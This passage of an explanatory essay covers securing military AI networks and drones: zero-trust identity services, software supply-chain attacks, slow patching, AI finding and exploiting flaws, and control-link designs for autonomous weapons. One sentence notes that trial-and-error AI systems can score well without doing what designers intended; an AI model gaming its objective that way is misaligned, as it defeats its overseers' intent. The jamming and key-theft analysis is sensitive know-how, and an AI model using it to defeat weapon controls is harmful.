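Zero trust also needs skilled operators. Stanton said that giving such a complex system to a command and expecting it to work without proper training "is a dream".

A more serious objection is that a unit under jamming may not be able to reach the identity service. If the network then refuses every request, the jammer has shut it down, but if it accepts every request, the enemy can break in by jamming the service first. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026) proposes storing identities and rules signed by commanders on each machine before a mission, then reducing the machine's permissions step by step while it is out of contact, much like the time limits described earlier. The design also has to stop captured machines from vouching for one another.

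Campbell estimates that the checks would take about 15 milliseconds on a small processor, plus or minus 40%. The estimate combines published benchmarks with engineering projections, and nobody has tested the whole design in the field. The approach is still better than all-or-nothing access, because an enemy who jams the identity service gains only the permissions the unit chose to leave open.

Zero trust also creates a new central target, the identity service. DISA's solicitation, as Mitchell quotes it, describes this service as a gateway that "governs all downstream security decisions". An intruder who controlled it could create a valid account for a nonexistent officer, with the right permissions, and that account would pass every later check.

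A recent breach shows how much damage an attack on a central system can do. In November 2026, sources told Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its applications include one that combines air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which manages the rest of the platform.

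After the discovery, the platform blocked updates to its applications, so staff could not install fixes just as companies were disclosing serious new flaws. All five sources were anonymous, the Air Force would not comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had stolen anything. The published accounts also don't show how far Cloud One had adopted zero trust, so the breach is weak evidence about whether zero trust works, but better evidence that no single management system should control everything. Experts cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, also by Bernstein (2026), called zero trust a moving target, not an end state.

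An army can reduce this risk by splitting the work. One service could confirm identities, another could set the rules, and a third could keep the logs, each with different administrators. Any change that affects many users could also require two people's signatures. This makes the system slower to manage, but such changes are much rarer than requests for data.

### Software from many suppliers

Segmentation cannot protect machines that all install the same malicious update. NGC2 has applications from over 60 vendors, and each application may contain hundreds of components that other people wrote.

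A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the software components in an application and their versions. When somebody announces a flaw in a widely used component, the army can search its inventories and find the affected applications in minutes. Without them, it would have to ask every vendor. But an inventory may be incomplete, and it doesn't show whether an application actually uses the faulty part of a component.

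Code scanners look for programming errors and known malicious code. Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious updates but also flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it will raise about 21 alarms, of which 20 are false. Staff who have investigated 20 false alarms may not examine the next one carefully. A planted weakness can also look like an honest mistake or normal code.

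A signature stops an enemy from altering an update after the vendor has signed it, but not before. In 2020 the US software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code while its software was being built. The company had signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it. To catch this kind of attack, an army can have a second team independently build the program from the same source code. If the process is exactly repeatable, the two copies should have the same hash, and a difference may mean that someone has tampered with one of them. Comparing the copies would not reveal malicious code already in the source.

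Arrington told Congress in 2025 that the Pentagon had begun a 90-day effort to design a faster approval process that would verify suppliers' code and development environments. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that since 8 September 2026 the Pentagon has also had procedures for software that developers write with AI.

A drone should also check its software each time it starts. A small program in permanent memory holds the manufacturer's public key and uses it to check the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which then checks the applications and AI models. These checks prevent the drone from running altered software after a restart, but they don't stop an attack on approved software that is already running.

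Updates can fail too, so the drone should keep two copies of its software. It installs the new version beside the old one, restarts, and rolls back to the old version if it cannot contact the ground station within a few minutes. An enemy could abuse rollback to make the drone run an old version with a known flaw. A hardware counter can prevent this by recording the oldest version the drone may run. The drone should raise the counter only after the new version has worked for a while, because it cannot return to the old version afterwards.

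### Why repairs reach the field slowly

After a vendor writes a patch, the unit still has to deliver and install it. A 50-megabyte update would take more than five and a half hours to send over a 20 kbit/s radio link, which is longer than most small drones can fly. Crews therefore usually install updates by cable, when a drone is on the ground and nobody needs it for the next mission. They also have to check that updated drones can still work with those running the old software.

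Testing on a few drones first reduces the danger of a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, but a small trial can easily miss the fault. If an update disables 10% of drones at random, a trial on two drones will reveal the problem only 19% of the time, and a trial on ten will reveal it 65% of the time.

Suppose a vendor needs seven days to write a repair for a software flaw, the army needs 14 to test it and seven to approve it, and crews need ten to install it on every drone, for a total of 38 days. If an AI model wrote the repair in an hour, the process would still take about 31 days. These times are invented, but they show why faster programming alone doesn't get repairs onto drones quickly. Meanwhile, an enemy who obtains the repair can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, then attack drones that haven't received the update.

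### AI in the race to find and repair flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated software repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that tried to find planted flaws in large open-source programs and repair them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. The challenge showed that automated repair could be fast and cheap, but the teams did not have to install the repairs on working equipment.

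AI models then became much better at exploiting flaws as well as finding them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic describes giving two of its models known flaws in the Firefox web browser. The older model produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on an ordinary user's computer. Still, defenders can no longer assume that turning a known flaw into an attack requires weeks of a specialist's work.

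The figures for repair are more mixed. Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Mozilla has experienced staff and can send updates to its users over the internet, but a small supplier of drone software may have neither advantage.

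Suppose a military system contains 1,000 flaws. The defender's AI finds 80% of them, the unit repairs half of those, and the enemy independently finds half of all the flaws. The enemy then knows of 300 unrepaired flaws. If the defender's AI improves and finds 90%, the number falls only to 275. If the AI still finds 80% but the unit repairs all of them, the number falls to 100. In this example, an army gains much more from faster repair than from better detection.

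Stanton argues that the Pentagon must automate changes to its networks and use AI agents to defend them, because human operators will not keep pace with AI-supported attacks. He warns that the networks are now so complicated that an automatic change could disrupt a military operation in unexpected ways, so he wants to standardise them first. Standardising would make fixes easier to test and install, but it would also leave more machines with the same flaws. It is probably worthwhile for equipment that the army can update within hours, and riskier for drones and radios whose fixes take weeks to arrive.

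A unit that cannot yet install a repair can still make a flaw harder to reach. If the server's video software has a flaw, for example, the ground stations can accept video only from approved drones and convert it before passing it on. The unit can also move the video software to a separate machine with no access to orders or keys. An intruder who exploits the flaw may then disrupt the video but will need another way to reach the command system.

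## Should military AI be connected less?

An army could avoid some of these problems by connecting fewer machines or keeping AI away from its weapons, but US Army leaders think that would be the bigger mistake.

### The case for speed

When the U.S. Army announced in July 2026 that NGC2 was ready to scale, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough". He argued that the side that finds a target, processes the data and strikes fastest wins. The Army said NGC2 shortens this sequence, so that units can attack more targets in less time, but gave no times or hit rates. General Ellis, whose division tested the network, called it "functional but not optimized". Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue more broadly that military advantage comes from collecting data, building models from it and putting those models into military systems. Isolating machines would make all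 three harder.

The argument from speed is plausible because targets move, but it depends on the reports being true. Suppose five of an army's 100 target reports are false. With a slow network, half of the real targets have moved before the guns fire, but staff have time to catch four in every five false reports, so the army hits about 48 real targets and one false one. With a fast network, the army can reach 90% of the real targets in time, but nobody has time to catch the false reports, so it hits about 86 real targets and five false ones. Many commanders would accept that. If an intruder makes 20 of the 100 reports false, the army hits 72 real targets and 20 false ones with the fast network, compared with 40 real targets and four false ones with the slow network.

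Some of the best evidence that connection helps comes from Ukraine, where several operations failed when the Starshield limits slowed Ukrainian drones. Experience elsewhere is more mixed. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* notes that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets on an unprecedented scale but raised concerns about bias and misidentification. India fielded an AI-supported air-defence network before it had finished writing the operating procedures.

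### Dependence and the temptation to strike first

The Starshield limits did so much harm because Ukraine had come to depend on the link. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), Schneider, a political scientist and former Air Force officer, argues that such dependence can make war more likely. She calls a military digitally enabled if networks merely help it fight, and digitally dependent if it cannot fight effectively without them. At the time, she thought that few states, if any, were completely dependent, but that the United States was moving in that direction.

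One of Schneider's examples is the radar of the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. With a digital upgrade, the missile has an advertised 72–99% chance of destroying its target, compared with 50% for the analogue version. But the new radar takes data from a network that an enemy can attack. Its operators also need less training, so they may not know how to override a deception by hand. She also describes a Navy red team that broke into the F-35 fighter's maintenance system without anyone noticing. An intruder in that system could ground a fleet if crews had no manual records to fall back on.

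She argues that in a crisis, dependence on networks gives both sides a reason to attack first. The weaker side's best hope is to cripple the stronger side's networks before the main fighting starts. The stronger side knows this and is tempted to destroy the weapons that threaten its networks.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weaker side might reason. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning if it waits and a 60% chance if it strikes first, and values peace as highly as an 80% chance of winning. If *q* is the chance that war will come anyway, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, so striking first is better once *q* exceeds one-third. Now suppose the stronger side keeps manual back-ups. These make it somewhat less efficient, so the weaker side's chance after waiting rises to 25%, but a first strike now gives it only a 35% chance. Striking first is then better only if *q* exceeds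 about 82%.

The logic is sound, but the historical evidence is thin. Schneider's main precedent is Japan, which depended on imported oil and attacked Pearl Harbor after a US embargo. She doesn't identify a war that digital dependence caused. The attack on KA-SAT fits her expectation that networks will be early targets, but nobody suggests that Ukraine's reliance on satellite modems caused Russia's invasion. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber capabilities on a crisis depends on the geopolitical conditions. In a later version of her argument, Schneider refers only to potential pockets of instability, where a state is digitally dependent and its enemies can exploit that.

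She recommends staying connected but being able to fight without the network. She wants weapons with manual modes, crews who practise off the network, and campaigns that don't rely on it. She admits that old equipment is expensive to keep and that manual practice takes time away from training on better tools. These preparations are probably worth the money and training time even if her theory of war is wrong, because jamming and ordinary faults also cut links. Soldiers in the NGC2 desert trial already did a small version of this by keeping whiteboard maps.

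### One flaw in every copy

Manual back-ups help when a network fails, but they don't stop a weapon that keeps working and attacks the wrong targets. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers weapons that select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. He measures their risk partly by "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. That harm depends on the weapon's ammunition, speed and range, and on how long the correction takes.

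Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a one-way drone, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. If a fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a friendly radar. Each weapon can destroy only one target, but a drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out.

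Copies of the same weapon share the same software, so a flaw or intrusion that affects one probably affects the rest. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose the 20 drones in the example network each carried four missiles, and a shared flaw made each drone fire at friendly vehicles once a minute. If a person had to approve every shot, the unit might stop after one or two mistakes. If the drones fired without approval, they would fire 60 missiles if a supervisor took three minutes to stop them, and all 80 if nobody could.

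Scharre's main military example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human operators were involved in both decisions to fire and did not prevent either shootdown. But they then regained control and halted the system, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. His claim is reasonable because at least one of the faults could have recurred, though nobody can test it.

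He accepts that autonomous weapons could react faster and keep fighting without communications. His argument relies on people making different mistakes, which is less likely when they all use the same data. One false entry in NGC2's data layer could mislead hundreds of officers at once. A person who approves each shot from a distance needs a link to the weapon, so tighter human control can require more connection.

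### Keeping AI away from weapons

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, Eckersley (2018) wanted militaries to keep AI out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work for the near future. The paper, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, begins with the weaknesses of AI itself. An enemy can fool image recognition, as researchers did by marking a turtle so that software identified it as a rifle. Systems that learn by trial and error can also find ways to score well without doing what their designers intended.

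Eckersley then argues that these models run on computers that attackers can usually break into. Because the machines share code, someone who seizes one drone may be able to seize all of them. He worries most that the automatic systems of two rival armies could react to each other and start a war by accident. He compares this to the 2010 stock market crash, in which trading programs made a sudden fall worse. Armies may not be able to recover from such failures the way markets generally can.

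He recommends using AI for logistics, repairs and cyber defence instead, and spending more on defensive security relative to attack. He also warns against asking people to make choices that an algorithm has already shaped. The Army has done this with NGC2, whose software nominates targets for a commander to approve.

Much of Eckersley's technical case still holds. Patterned film still fooled recognition models about 70% of the time in the 2026 scale-model test, and AI has helped Mozilla fix hundreds of Firefox flaws, which supports his advice to use AI for cyber defence. But his proposed limits may be too broad. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. For example, software that steers a drone for its last few seconds raises different problems from software that summarises intercepted messages.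 Eckersley does separate logistics from weapons, but that separation is hard to maintain in NGC2, where both kinds of application share data. If access rules are weak, an intruder who gets in through a fuel-reporting tool could reach the target reports.

Rivals may not show the same restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD’s AI Balancing Act* warns that extreme scepticism could give the advantage to less scrupulous competitors, though it also warns against overconfidence in today's AI. Eckersley proposes that rival militaries negotiate limits, but he concedes that traditional verification methods might not work. Satellite images of the kind used to monitor missile silos cannot show whether a drone's software waits for human approval before firing.

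### The control-link dilemma

A drone that takes no orders in flight cannot be hijacked by radio, but its own side cannot recall it either. Scharre recounts a case from April 1999 in which a US crew was steering a missile by video towards a suspected radar site in Serbia. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer saw that the target looked like a church and steered the missile into an empty field. Without a link to its crew, the missile would probably have hit the church.

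Suppose the 20 drones carry weapons and have orders to attack vehicles in a valley for 30 minutes. The unit could give them an authenticated stop command. Before take-off, it chooses a random 256-bit number, keeps it secret and loads only its hash onto the drones. To stop the attack, the commander broadcasts the number. Each drone hashes what it receives and stops if the result matches. An enemy who captures a drone gets the hash but cannot compute the number from it.

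The number is only 32 bytes long, so the unit can send it slowly, which makes the signal hard to jam. At 200 bits a second over a 20 MHz band, the message takes 1.3 seconds and has a processing gain of 50 dB. In the earlier example, a jammer that could block an unspread link from 30 kilometres would have to come within about 100 metres to block this one. If it still blocked nine attempts in ten at random, the unit would need 22 attempts, or about half a minute, for a 90% chance of reaching a particular drone. The drone can keep firing during that time, and the attack continues if the jammer blocks every attempt.

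Anyone who steals the drones' stop code can stop them but cannot use it to make them attack. The unit needs a new code for each mission, since an enemy can record the old one and replay it. A separate circuit should receive the code and disarm the weapon, because an intruder who controls the drone's main software could make it ignore the command.

Permission that expires has the opposite weakness. Suppose a drone may attack for only five minutes after its last signed renewal. If the link fails, the attack ends without a stop command. But an enemy can disarm all 20 drones by jamming them for five minutes, and a malfunctioning drone can do a lot of harm before its permission expires. Someone who steals the renewal key can also prolong the attack. If the unit renews permission automatically, nobody is deciding whether the attack should continue.

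A drone can follow limits on area and time without a communications link. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes could reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. Confining it to a valley of 10 square kilometres shrinks that area nearly 800-fold. But it may still attack an ambulance in the valley, and false navigation signals could lead it to apply the limits in the wrong place.

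The unit could also require a person to approve each shot. Scharre points out that the drone can send a picture of the target at fairly low bandwidth. But jamming the link then prevents new attacks, because the drone can't get approval. A false picture can also deceive the approver, and too many requests can overwhelm them. With 60 requests an hour, one officer has a minute for each and may start approving them without looking carefully. If the weapon has no link of its own, approval doesn't help when someone walks into the target area after the drone releases it, because the officer can't call it off.

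| Design | If the enemy blocks the link | If the enemy steals the key | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The attack continues | The enemy can stop the attack | The commander notices a mistake too late |
| Expiring permission | The attack ends after a delay | The enemy can prolong the attack | The drone makes a mistake before expiry |
| Area and time limits | No effect | No key needed in flight | The drone hits a wrong target inside the area |
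| Human approval | No new attacks | The enemy can approve attacks | A person approves a false target |

A unit can combine these designs. Area and time limits should apply to every mission because they work without a link. Near civilians, each shot should also need approval, even though this lets a jammer prevent the attack. Against incoming missiles, waiting for approval may be more dangerous, and militaries already let some supervised defensive weapons fire without approval for each shot. One possible compromise, used in some Ukrainian drones, is for an operator to choose the target while the link works and for the drone to complete the attack if jamming then cuts the link. The operator can no longer call off the attack after that, but the drone isn't supposed to choose another target.

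### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's rules, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, was still current in June 2026. According to an official department summary, weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an Army colonel who said in 2021 that a person had to authorise each engagement.

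The directive is more specific about ending an attack. A weapon must finish within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 version specified only time. A weapon can satisfy this rule without a radio link by stopping on its own, and it must do so if jamming prevents it from reaching an operator.

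The directive requires protection against tampering and intrusion in proportion to the harm that interference could cause, and refers designers to a separate Pentagon instruction for the details. Testing must give confidence that the weapon works against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 version added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to understand and audit the technology and data sources.

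These rules may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. CSIS proposes defining the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system. That definition would fit NGC2, where one program nominates a target and another sends the mission to the guns. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead.

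The Pentagon has meanwhile pushed to adopt AI faster and with fewer restrictions from suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, intended to help the Pentagon buy technology as quickly as it changes (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

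Some senators want firmer rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, though it did not spell out what human judgment should involve. Human judgment could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person sets the limits before launch. A drone that chooses its own targets inside an area marked by an officer would meet only the second standard. Incident reports would be especially useful because the arguments for and against these weapons still rest largely on analogies and hypothetical failures.
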